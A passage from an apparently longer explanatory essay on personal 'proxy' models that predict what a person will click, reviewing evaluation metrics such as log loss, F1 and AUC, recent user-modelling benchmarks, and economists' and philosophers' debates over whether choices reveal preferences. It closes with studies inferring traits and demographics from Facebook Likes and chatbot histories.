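The log shows which posts the person opened, so the ten-post test needs no judge. It needs a better measure than accuracy, because if the person opens two of the ten posts, a model can be 80 percent accurate without any skill by always predicting "skip". This problem, the base-rate trap, occurs when one outcome is much more common than the other.

Log loss avoids the trap by scoring probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. For each post, it takes the probability that the model gave to what actually happened and calculates the negative natural logarithm. The average over *n* posts is

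−(1/*n*) Σ [*yᵢ* ln *pᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) ln(1 − *pᵢ*)],

where *pᵢ* is the predicted probability that the person opens post *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if they opened it and 0 if they didn't. The unit is the nat, and lower is better.

Suppose a model gives every post a 0.2 probability of being opened. Its loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 on each opened post and −ln 0.8 = 0.22 on each skipped post. With two posts opened and eight skipped, the total is 5.0, or 0.50 nats per post. A model that gives 0.7 to the two opened posts and 0.1 to the others has a loss of 0.36 on each opened post and 0.11 on each skipped post, for an average of 0.16. The table adds a few other models for the same session and counts a probability above 0.5 as a prediction that the person will open the post.

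| Prediction | Accuracy | Log loss (nats per post) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every post | 80% | infinite |
| 0.01 for every post | 80% | 0.93 |
| 0.2 for every post | 80% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for one opened and one skipped post, 0.02 for the rest | 80% | 0.65 |
| 0.45 for the same two posts, 0.13 for the rest | 80% | 0.44 |
| 0.7 for both opened posts, 0.1 for the rest | 100% | 0.16 |

The first five models have the same accuracy but would differ greatly in usefulness. The fourth and fifth favor the same two posts and are right about one of them. The fourth's probabilities are so extreme that its log loss is worse than if it had given every post 0.2, while the fifth scores better because its probabilities are more moderate. Log loss suits this purpose because it penalizes overconfidence, and a proxy needs reliable probabilities to decide when to act alone and when to ask.

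The baseline score for this test is 0.50, and a model that has learned what people in general click on provides a harder baseline. A single session is far too short for either comparison, since someone who opens a fifth of all posts will open none in about one session in ten. The average should therefore cover hundreds of posts. Perplexity, which Gwern lists among the few meaningful tests of a proxy, is *e* raised to the power of the log loss. It falls from 1.65 for the model that always gives 0.2 to 1.17 for the best model in the table.

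In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built Coco, an assistant that watches a person's screen and decides when to offer help. They first tested three small models without any personal training, using work sessions in which another model played four types of user. The models were right about 65 percent of the time because they mostly stayed silent, which was usually correct. But they identified only 8 to 19 percent of the moments when the simulated user wanted help.

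Shao and colleagues therefore rely on the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the offers were welcome) with recall (how many of the moments that called for help the assistant noticed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An assistant that never offers help has zero recall and gets an F1 of 0.

Large language models can also err in the other direction. On Kuaishou, users liked, shared, bought or otherwise engaged in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and Chen and colleagues found that models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated engagement by 40 to 60 percent. According to *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026), this happens easily with advertisements because people hardly look at display ads, so someone may be interested in a product and still ignore its ad. A model that bases its predictions only on whether the person would like the item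 will predict far too many clicks.

A developer can correct much of this by scaling the probabilities down until they match how often the person responds. Scaling doesn't change which posts the model ranks highest, so it can't fix errors in what the model has learned about the person's taste.

Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't show why a prediction is uncertain. If a model gives a 0.5 probability that a person will open a post about chess, the person may open about half of all chess posts, or the model may have data on only two of them. More data would reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. *Vision* (2026), which discusses assistants in the home, proposes that systems estimate the two kinds separately.

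### Written propositions about the person

LongNAP stores much of what it learns about a user in its weights, where nobody can read it, while a general user model stores it in ordinary sentences. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns screenshots, emails or other observations into propositions about the user, each with a confidence level. After an invitation appears on the screen, the system might record that the user is invited to a friend's wedding (confidence 1.0) and that the user needs to buy or rent a suit (confidence 0.4).

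The system generates propositions about the user from the latest observations, retrieves older ones on related subjects, and revises them using the new evidence. Each proposition also has a decay value, because "is a PhD student" stays true much longer than "is debugging a memory leak". A separate check is meant to leave out information that the user would not expect the system to record.

The researchers built such models from the recent email of 18 people, who rated 76 percent of the propositions accurate on average, including all of those with the highest confidence. Five other people then ran an assistant based on the system for five days, and two asked to keep it afterwards.

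These figures are much better than LongNAP's 0.38, but they measure something easier. The proposition "is interested in hiking" can be accurate without helping to predict which of three posts about hiking someone will open. The participants also judged statements about themselves, and people tend to accept such statements when they are plausible but vague. The advantage of propositions is that users can read, correct and delete them. They also work with any language model, since an application only has to copy the relevant ones into the prompt.

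Coco combines propositions of this kind with learning from the user's reactions. If the user accepts an offer of help, Coco counts its decision as correct. If the user dismisses the offer, or asks for help after Coco has offered none, it counts the decision as a mistake and revises its instructions or weights. Ten people spent a week using the version that revises its instructions, and its F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of them received no suggestion they found helpful.

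That study had no comparison group, and its true scores are probably lower than reported because it counted a missed opportunity only when a user explicitly asked for help. The test with simulated users allows a cleaner comparison. With the smallest of the three models, F1 was 0.19 without any personal information and 0.39 when the prompt included the exact description used to simulate the user. Learning from feedback raised it to 0.48, so examples of what a person accepted and refused helped more than a correct description of that person. But nearly all of the gain came from the two types of user who wanted plenty of help, and learning made no difference for the type who wanted help only when stuck.

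Descriptions can also track a person's current state of mind. *ShopMind* (2026) tracks a shopper's uncertainties and intentions, simulates several possible next actions, and picks one that fits both the individual and how real shoppers behave. *Act2Intention* (2026) predicts what a phone user will want to do next from earlier intentions, a description of the user, and the time, then shows the user its prediction to confirm when the phone wakes.

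### The history in the context window

Copying the person's history into the prompt is the easiest method to set up, since it needs no training. The best evidence on how well it works comes from OmniBehavior, Chen and colleagues' Kuaishou benchmark. It covers 200 people over three months in late 2025 and includes 22 kinds of action, such as likes, purchases, watching time and messages to customer service. A model receives a short profile, up to 32,000 tokens of context and the current situation, and must predict how the person responds.

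The best of eleven models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100. Three engineering graduates who searched the same histories by hand averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks. They erred mainly by missing relevant evidence in the long logs, so a higher score is possible. Some newer models may now match the graduates.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the models used a person's history by removing it or replacing it with someone else's. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case in which the person responded above one in which they didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 with the person's own history, 0.52 with none and 0.49 with another user's, so nearly all of its ability to predict these choices came from the person's own history. Anyone who builds a proxy could run the same swap. If the score doesn't drop, the proxy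 hasn't learned anything specific to the person it represents.

Adding more history soon stops helping. Chen and colleagues tested history windows from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens on 66 users with very long logs and found that longer windows did not consistently improve predictions. Summarizing the history or retrieving similar situations helped only slightly. A summary can leave out the detail that matters, and a search for similar situations may miss a video that led to a purchase two weeks later.

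Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, that including a few earlier screenshots of a shopping session improved predictions. Beyond a moderate number, accuracy leveled off and then dipped slightly, while the computation required kept rising. Their simulator, RecVerse, keeps only the latest screens as images. It stores earlier events as short notes, summarizes what the shopper seems to want, and is trained to recognize when to record something.

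General-purpose models also tend to make simulated people too similar to one another. Chen and colleagues measured how much a person's behavior varied over time as a fraction of how much it differed from other people's. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated users, so two different simulated users looked almost as alike as one simulated user at two different times. For reasons like this, research on shopping has largely moved from prompting models to training them. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) describes the shift, from an early finding that prompts alone don't reproduce real customers' behavior to systems trained with rewards for matching that behavior, first for customers in general and then for individuals.

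How well such a system works depends heavily on what it is rewarded for. Tang and colleagues point out that real logs are full of noise, such as scrolling too far and immediately going back, and that a model trained to match each step will learn the noise too. It can also get most steps right and still produce an unrealistic session. If nine out of ten actions are scrolls, a simulator that always scrolls is 90 percent accurate but never simulates a purchase.

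RecVerse therefore receives rewards for whole sessions. For each type of action, such as clicks or purchases, it pays a penalty of

|simulated count − real count| / (real count + 0.1).

Predicting five clicks when the shopper made two brings a penalty of 3/2.1, or about 1.4, but predicting one purchase when the shopper bought nothing brings a penalty of 1/0.1, or 10. A second reward checks whether the chosen items belong to the same categories as the real ones. This is enough for an online shop that wants realistic test customers. A proxy would have to be more exact, because a person who wanted one pair of sandals won't be satisfied with another pair from the same category.

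### Continual weight updates

Dynamic evaluation, Gwern's preferred method, works one token at a time. The model assigns probabilities to the next token, then adjusts its weights slightly to make the actual token more likely. Because the model predicts each new piece of the log before training on it, it never needs a separate test set, and the constant updates mean it never falls far behind the person's current interests.

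Adjusting the model's weights accounts for most of the extra cost. Running text through a model takes one pass, and calculating how to change the weights takes a second pass that requires about twice as much computation. Models also save intermediate results for text they have already processed, and every change to the weights makes those results slightly outdated. A provider also can't easily process many customers' requests together when each customer has a different model. Gwern expects to recover some of the money because a model that has absorbed a person's history can be smaller or use a shorter context window. The savings should be largest for people who differ most from the text the model originally learned from.

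New training can also damage old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Gwern considers it largely solved for large models, provided that the training data includes a small share of general text, perhaps 5 percent. He is more concerned that models make poor use of what they learn this way. A model trained on "A is B" may fail when someone asks about B, even though it could answer easily with the same sentence in its context window. He proposes having the model write summaries, paraphrases, and questions and answers about the log, then training on those as well.

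LongNAP's results are consistent with this concern. The same model scored 0.21 after plain supervised fine-tuning on two weeks of someone's actions, barely more than the 0.20 it scored with retrieved examples and no training. The score improved much more when the model also learned to write comments on the log and search them. These results don't directly test dynamic evaluation, because the fine-tuned models stopped learning before the test week began. Shaikh and colleagues have released a version called powerNAP that learns continuously from new activity and discards the data after use, but they report no scores for it.

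Coco includes a small comparison of changing a model's weights and rewriting its instructions. Rewriting the instructions worked better for two of the three models, and changing the weights worked better for the third. Instructions are also easier to inspect and undo, so rewriting them seems a sensible place to start when there are only a few days of data. LongNAP needed far more equipment, a server with eight high-end graphics chips. Serving separate weights to every user also remains a practical problem.

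Most of the text in a log of choices is the posts in the person's feed, and the person's responses take up only a few words. If a model trains equally on every token, most of its training will go toward predicting what the feed shows. Training it to predict only the tokens that record a response, with the posts as context, would focus the training on the person's decisions.

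## Why a choice does not settle what the person prefers

A model that predicts which posts someone will open has learned that person's behavior, but most people who want a proxy also want it to learn their preferences. The usual method is revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they choose. It comes from economics, where critics have argued for more than fifty years about when it goes wrong.

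### From consistent choices to a ranking

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938. At the time, economists explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a person gets from goods, which nobody could measure. Samuelson looked for what economists could learn from purchases alone. His main condition was that a person's choices be consistent. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they should never buy the other when they could afford the first.

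Suppose a person picks post A over B, B over C, and A over C. The ranking A, B, C fits all three choices. If they pick C over A instead, the choices form a circle and no ranking fits. Later economists proved that when someone's purchases contain no such circles, there is always a utility function that fits them. This function assigns each option a number so that the chosen option always has the highest number of those available. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 300, 2 and 1.

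Moscati (2019) argues in *Not a behaviorist* that from about mid-1938 Samuelson supported a theory that kept utility as a ranking. Moscati therefore finds it misleading to portray the young Samuelson, as many accounts do, as a behaviorist who wanted to remove utility from economics. Some later economists went further than Samuelson and held that a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices.

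Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that people may follow a rule that serves them well without wanting what their choices suggest. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. Two writers who follow each other online can be in the same position. Suppose liking a post takes the giver 1 unit of effort and brings the other writer 3 units of attention. Each writer could save the effort by withholding likes, but each gains a net 2 units when they exchange likes and nothing when neither gives any. Writers who keep exchanging likes leave perfectly consistent logs, and a model trained on those logs would treat them as loving each other's work, whether or not they do.

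Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives or values. Suppose a news site offers someone a full report on an election debate and a short summary, and they open the report. On another day the site also offers a video of the debate, and they open the summary. By the usual definition these choices are inconsistent, because adding the video changed which of the other two the person chose. The choices make sense if the person meant to watch the video afterwards and only wanted a quick introduction.

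Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, calls the notion of revealed preference unclear and wants economists to abandon it. His main reason is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A reader who prefers one newspaper's long report may open a rival's summary because they wrongly think the long report is behind a paywall. Nobody could work out the reader's preference from the click without knowing about that belief.

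Hausman also draws on game theory, where players care a great deal about outcomes that only the other player can choose. For example, a freelance writer who pitches an article to an editor wants it accepted, but no log of the writer's behavior will contain the choice between accepting and rejecting it, because the editor makes that choice.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, thinks these arguments call for only a limited concession. She argues that economists need to know what people believe in order to describe their options, but can still treat preference as a pattern in choices. On that view, the reader chose the summary from a list that did not include the report, so the click is not evidence of how much they like the report. Thoma acknowledges in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most philosophers in the field disagree with her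 and regard preferences as mental states.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that either side has solved the problem of describing the options. In *Objects of revealed preference*, he points out that beliefs come in degrees. Whether someone takes an apple they suspect is made of wax depends on how strong the suspicion is and how bad a wax apple would be. He also shows that many descriptions fit a single choice. A person who takes an apple and leaves a banana may prefer apples, may be saving the banana for a friend, or may prefer whatever is on the left. Including every detail that could matter doesn't help, because then no option appears twice and the log contains no patterns.

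Anyone who builds a proxy has to decide which details of each choice the log will store, because a model can only learn preferences about those details. If the log stores only each post's topic and author, the model can't learn that the person opens anything a certain friend has shared, and it will attribute those clicks to the topics.

### From a click to a preference

If a person opened post A and skipped post B, we can infer that they prefer A to B only by assuming that they saw both posts, understood what they were, were free to open either, and opened the one they preferred. Each of these assumptions is regularly wrong in ordinary media use.

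Someone who never noticed option B has not turned it down. Correcting for where options appear on the screen helps, but these corrections rely on averages. If a cookie banner covered B one evening, only a screenshot from that evening would show it.

Misleading headlines break the assumption that the person understood the options. Opening an article is a gamble, since the reader has seen only the headline. Suppose a surprising story about the mayor would be worth 5 to a reader if true, and a false one would be worth −2 because it wastes their time. If the reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the headline is accurate, the gamble is worth

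0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 3.6,

which beats a reliable article worth 3. The story turns out to be false, but the log now contains a choice of a false story over a reliable one. A more suspicious reader with exactly the same preferences, who gives the headline a 50 percent chance, values the gamble at 1.5 and opens the reliable article. A third reader, equally suspicious but fascinated by the mayor, might value a true story at 9.2. For that reader the gamble is again worth 3.6, so their click looks the same as the trusting reader's.

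People watch many videos because their work requires it. A teacher might watch forty videos about volcanoes in a week to prepare a lesson and never choose to watch another. She wanted the lesson and was hardly free to skip the videos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. The time of day may help a model tell work from leisure, though not for people who do both throughout the evening.

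Habit is a harder case because the person saw the options, understood them and could have chosen otherwise. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines someone who says they love classical music but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. That is more than two hours a day, which is good evidence that the person will play Taylor Swift tomorrow, but it is less clear that it shows which music they like more. They might put on the same playlist every morning without thinking, or play it while they cook and save classical music for when they can listen closely.

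*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model might predict this person's behavior very well and still fail to identify what they value.

### The noisy-choice model

Even someone with clear preferences and accurate beliefs sometimes taps the wrong post. The standard noisy-choice model allows for this by making better options more likely without making them certain. For two options, the odds of choosing A over B are

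P(A) / P(B) = exp(*b*(*u*_A − *u*_B)),

where *u*_A and *u*_B are how much the person values each option and *b* is how carefully they choose. If *b* is 0, they choose at random. As *b* grows, they pick the better option almost every time.

Suppose A is worth 2 more than B to a person who chooses carelessly, with *b* = 0.5. The exponent is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the odds of choosing A are *e*, or about 2.7 to 1, and the person chooses A 73 percent of the time. Now suppose A is worth only 1 more than B to someone who chooses more carefully, with *b* = 1. The exponent is again 1, so this person also chooses A 73 percent of the time. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether someone has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a weaker preference and chooses carefully.

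Doubling every utility and halving *b* leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so even a million more choices of the same kind would fit both explanations equally well. The difference would appear only if something changed how carefully people choose. If a calmer app brought both people to *b* = 2, the first would choose A 98 percent of the time and the second 88 percent.

A log can still show how strong one person's wishes are relative to each other, as long as *b* stays the same. If the person chooses A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 88 percent of the time, the natural logarithms of the odds are about 1 and 2, so the gap between B and C is about twice the gap between A and B, whatever the value of *b*.

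People probably don't choose with the same care all day. Suppose someone picks long articles over short videos 88 percent of the time at noon but only 62 percent at midnight. The logarithm of the odds has fallen from 2 to 0.5. Either their preference for articles is a quarter as strong at midnight, or it is unchanged and they are choosing with a quarter of the care. A proxy that picks what to show them at midnight should offer more videos in the first case and keep the articles in the second.

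The model also treats every error as random. As long as *b* is positive, it assigns a higher value to the option a person chooses more often. Evans and colleagues warn that if a bias keeps leading someone away from what they want, the model will infer that they don't want it. Allowing *b* to be negative makes preferences even harder to infer. Someone for whom A is worth 1 less than B, with a *b* of −1, will also choose A 73 percent of the time, because −1 × −1 = 1. The choices alone can't rule out that a person usually picks what they like less, although nobody would believe that about a real person.

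### Telling goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this problem. It describes a person by a reward function *R*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's biases and errors. The person's policy *π* is what they would do in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = *π*.

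Even if the observer already knows the person's entire policy *π* and can predict everything they do, any reward function *R* fits the behavior. For every *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and still produces *π*, so the observer has no evidence against it.

The table gives the explanation most people would accept for why someone opens misleading headlines every evening, and four others that predict the same clicks.

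| Explanation | What the person wants | How they go about it |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*, *R*), the sensible one | True and interesting news | Fairly well, but headlines sometimes fool them |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | By fixed rules that have nothing to do with wants |
| Greedy planner | To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| Anti-greedy planner | To avoid everything they do | By taking the worst action every time |
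| (−*p*, −*R*) | False and dull news | By working against their own wishes, with an occasional lapse |

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than a program for the policy. The three pairs in the middle of the table consist of that program plus a line or two of code, so they are about as short as possible. The last pair differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so it is about as simple, even though it reverses everything the person wants.

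These results hold for any reasonable programming language, which rules out one invented to give the sensible explanation a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the three short ones. A program for the sensible explanation would have to specify how strongly each bias affects the person, including, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to influence how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one well-known puzzle about gambles, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

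Even if the conjecture were false, the observer still could not choose between the sensible explanation and its reverse. An agent that acted on the wrong one could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, its losses under some reward function are at least half the largest possible.

This result is easy to overstate. The rival explanations in the table are absurd, and people routinely infer one another's wishes with reasonable success. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute that success to shared assumptions that people could not have learned from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A proxy also needs normative assumptions, and an assumption that nobody has chosen deliberately can be a bad one. For example, a system that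 shows people manipulative advertisements and treats the sales as evidence that they love the products relies on the assumption that buyers don't make mistakes.

### Biases, statements and reasons as evidence

One reply is to build known biases into the model. Evans and colleagues did this for temptation, using hyperbolic discounting. In their example, a reward *d* days away is worth its amount divided by 1 + *d*. Someone choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. If the payments are 30 and 31 days away, the values are about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. But when the thirtieth day comes, they switch to the $100.

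The researchers modeled people walking through a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two donut stores. One of them, Alice, sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but knows she would also go in if she passed the store, so she takes a longer route that avoids it.

In another example, a person ends up at a donut store on two trips out of three and at the café on the third. A model that allows only for random errors infers that the person prefers donuts. A model that also allows for temptation gives a 59 percent probability that they prefer the café, and a higher one if it starts from the assumption that large random errors are less likely. Adding one realistic bias can therefore reverse the conclusion from the same three choices, although 59 percent is not much better than a coin toss and a grid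 with four places to eat is much simpler than a phone. In an experiment, 120 people who had already seen Alice and Beth go to the café also gave their highest ratings to the explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

This suggests that a proxy's log should record how the person reached each choice as well as the choice itself. Someone who opens an article from a bookmark, even though the app's home page would have been quicker, may be avoiding the videos on the home page, as Beth avoided the donuts.

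Kőszegi and Rabin's *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* gives a case in which a bias makes a preference easier to infer. After a coin has come up heads six times in a row, a person arranges to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, they arrange the opposite. If the person likes to bet on the coin changing sides, these choices don't show which berry they prefer. But if the person believes the gambler's fallacy, that a run of heads makes tails more likely, they put blueberries on the side they think is more likely both times, so they must prefer blueberries.

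This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the bias models are themselves normative assumptions. Someone had to decide that Alice gave in to temptation rather than changed her mind. Most people would probably agree about the smoker who regrets smoking, but many cases are less clear, such as a person who stays up late reading about medieval ships and is tired the next day.

The person's own statements can help with these cases. Suppose someone watches an hour of short videos every night, and a model gives a 50 percent probability that they enjoy the videos and a 50 percent probability that they get stuck and wish they hadn't. Both explanations predict the log equally well, so another year of recordings would not change these probabilities. Then the person says, "I should watch less of this." If people who get stuck say so 60 percent of the time and people who enjoy the videos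 say so 20 percent of the time, the probability that this person gets stuck rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75 percent.

Using statements this way also requires assuming that they are at least somewhat sincere and accurate. Speech is also behavior, so a stubborn enough observer could explain it away like any other. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order. Even so, treating what people say as evidence of what they want seems much safer than assuming that they want everything they click on.

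How a person reached a decision can also help show what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, now a poker player with a very strong hand, who decides to match Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and expect to because her cards are strong. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, because he seems confident, that his hand is even better than hers. She would make the same bet in either case, but knowing her reasoning would distinguish the two. Interaction logs occasionally contain evidence of a person's reasoning, such as a search for a website's name just before the person decides whether to trust its article, but they rarely contain more than that.

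### When good prediction is enough

Someone building a proxy might argue that it only has to predict. This seems right for jobs like guessing which two posts the owner will open, where it makes no difference whether the owner opens them out of curiosity, duty or habit. The observer that Armstrong and Mindermann imagine can't tell what a person wants, but it would get a perfect score on the ten-post test every time. Limiting the proxy to prediction also avoids the risk of a designer deciding which of the owner's habits are mistakes.

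An explanation that fits a person's past choices may fail when the proxy faces choices that its owner never faced. An imaginary observer could know what the person would do in every possible situation, but a real log covers only the situations that have come up. Two explanations can both fit the whole log and still predict different choices in the next situation.

Suppose someone watches cooking videos for an hour every evening. They may want to learn to cook or to relax after work, and both explanations predict another cooking video tomorrow. Then a new service offers to turn each video into a one-page recipe for a small monthly fee, and the proxy has to decide whether to subscribe. If the person wants to learn, the service could save them most of an hour a day. If they want to relax, it is worthless. The log doesn't show which they want, because until now the only way to get the recipe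 was to watch the video. A proxy for Evans and colleagues' smoker would have a similar problem with a new program for quitting, since its log would record thousands of cigarettes but no choices about such programs.

These cases would be common for a proxy as ambitious as Gwern's, because most of what it did would have no close precedent in the log. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that two of the usual reasons for learning someone's goals instead of copying their behavior are the need to work in new environments and the need to outperform people.

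A language model can make predictions about new situations because it was trained on text about how many other people behaved in similar ones. If that text indicates that most people who watch cooking videos every night rarely cook the dishes, the model may predict that its owner would not subscribe. This prediction may well be right, but it assumes that the owner resembles other people, and a proxy is supposed to capture how the owner differs from them.

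A more cautious proxy would keep several explanations of its owner's behavior and check whether they all support the same action. If they do, it can act without knowing which explanation is right. If they don't, as with the recipe service, it could quickly ask the owner why they watch the videos.

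## What passive records reveal about a person, and what only questions reveal

A proxy can learn a good deal about its owner from the passive record, which is whatever a recorder collects while the person goes about their day without answering questions. How much it can learn depends on whether it is trying to learn the person's habits, tastes, traits or values. Someone who checks the football results every morning has a habit. If they would choose football over cricket wherever both were on offer, they have a taste for it. Traits, such as being outgoing or anxious, appear across many situations. Values are what a person thinks matters, such as honesty or loyalty to friends. A habit can outlast the taste that started it, and two people can vote for the same party because of opposite values, so evidence about one of the four is often weak evidence about the others.

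### Traits from Facebook Likes

Two studies of Facebook Likes popularized the idea that ordinary traces disclose traits. Users clicked Like to publicly approve of pages, photos and posts. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Likes, demographic profiles and psychological test results of more than 58,000 volunteers. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes their method. They started with a table that had a row for each person and a column for each of 55,000 Likes, with a 1 wherever the person had liked that item. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to compress each row into 100 numbers, which capture groups of Likes that tend to occur together. Finally, they looked for the weighted sum of those numbers that best predicted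 each characteristic.

A talk abstract on the Data Science Lab's site gives the main results. The model correctly distinguished gay men from heterosexual men in 88 percent of cases, African Americans from white Americans in 95 percent, and Democrats from Republicans in 85 percent. It predicted people's scores for openness, the personality trait that includes curiosity about new ideas, almost as accurately as their earlier scores on the same personality test would.

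The percentages describe pairs of people, like the AUC scores in the Kuaishou benchmark. Given one gay man and one heterosexual man, the model identifies the gay man 88 percent of the time. Identifying the gay men in a larger group is much harder. Suppose a model this good flags 80 percent of gay men and 20 percent of heterosexual men. In a group of 1,000 men, 50 of whom are gay, it flags 40 gay men and 190 heterosexual men, so more than four out of five flags are wrong.

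Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) compared this kind of model with human judges in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. Their 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.56, while ratings by the volunteers' Facebook friends correlated at 0.49. Only a spouse came close to the computer's accuracy, according to Stanford News (2015). Likes also predicted some life outcomes better than the volunteers' own questionnaire scores did, which suggests that traces can contain information that people's answers lack.

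A correlation of 0.56 explains only about 31% (0.56²) of the variation between people. Other research has mostly found weaker correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites one review with average correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and another with an overall average of about 0.3.

Likes are also an unusual kind of trace because people knew their friends could see them, which made a Like partly a statement about oneself. A log of what someone privately opened and skipped might reveal either more or less about them than Likes do.

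### Browsing, chat and viewing records

Research on browsing mostly concerns habits. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing*, Elsaghbini (2026) used large sets of anonymous browsing records to identify users reliably from short sessions. He also predicted the next website they would visit with high accuracy, using their long-term patterns and recent activity. Adding information from a language model about what the sites meant improved the results only marginally. A model can therefore predict someone's next site well by learning the order in which they usually visit sites, without learning what they get from any of them.

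People tell chatbots much more about themselves. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analyzed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that an automatic filter flagged as stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Then they asked an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to infer each user's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages. Its weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for each group in proportion to the group's size, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

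The model often relied on stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It classified nearly half of the women as men and placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in that age group. A proxy that fills gaps in its owner's record this way learns about groups the owner belongs to, or that it assumes the owner belongs to.

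For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories and answers to a longer questionnaire, so they could compare four kinds of record from the same people.

| What the model inferred | YouTube viewing | YouTube searches | Google searches | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Religion | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Education | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
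| Income | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Age group | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The gender scores look better than they are, because 174 of the 212 users were men and guessing "man" every time would score 0.74. The viewing history gave the worst results for everything except religion. This is discouraging for a proxy that learns from a feed, because scrolling is more like watching what a platform offers than like typing a search or describing a problem. Politics was also hard to infer, and even a correct prediction of someone's vote would not show which values led them to it.

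Personality seems harder to infer from conversation than these demographic facts. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict people's answers to individual items on a ten-item personality questionnaire. Even the best model's predictions correlated with the answers at only 0.05 for being reserved, −0.02 for being outgoing, and 0.17 for finding fault with others. Single items are noisier than full scales, which explains some of the weakness. Another explanation is that people rarely say anything judgmental unprompted, so the conversations contained little evidence about fault-finding.

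Tastes are easier to observe, but a proxy can learn someone's tastes and still serve that person badly. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o information about 1,000 Facebook users, including ten pages each person followed and a summary of their status updates. The model then made 50 choices for each person, each between two other pages the person followed, so neither option was a mistake. The personalized agent's choices covered a range of topics 0.31 standard deviations narrower than random picks from the same pairs. An agent with no personal information narrowed the range less, by 0.21, but favored popular pages more.

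In a second experiment, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts from lists of 150, and agents chose from the same lists on their behalf. An agent with a summary of the person's ChatGPT history picked more unusual items than the person had, but again from a narrower range than the impersonal agent did. The range was probably narrower because the agent picks the most likely option each time. If someone watches documentaries on 60 percent of evenings, comedies on 30 percent and horror films on 10 percent, the best guess for any one evening is a documentary, so an agent that always follows its best guess will choose only documentaries.

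### The argument that daily life is repetitive

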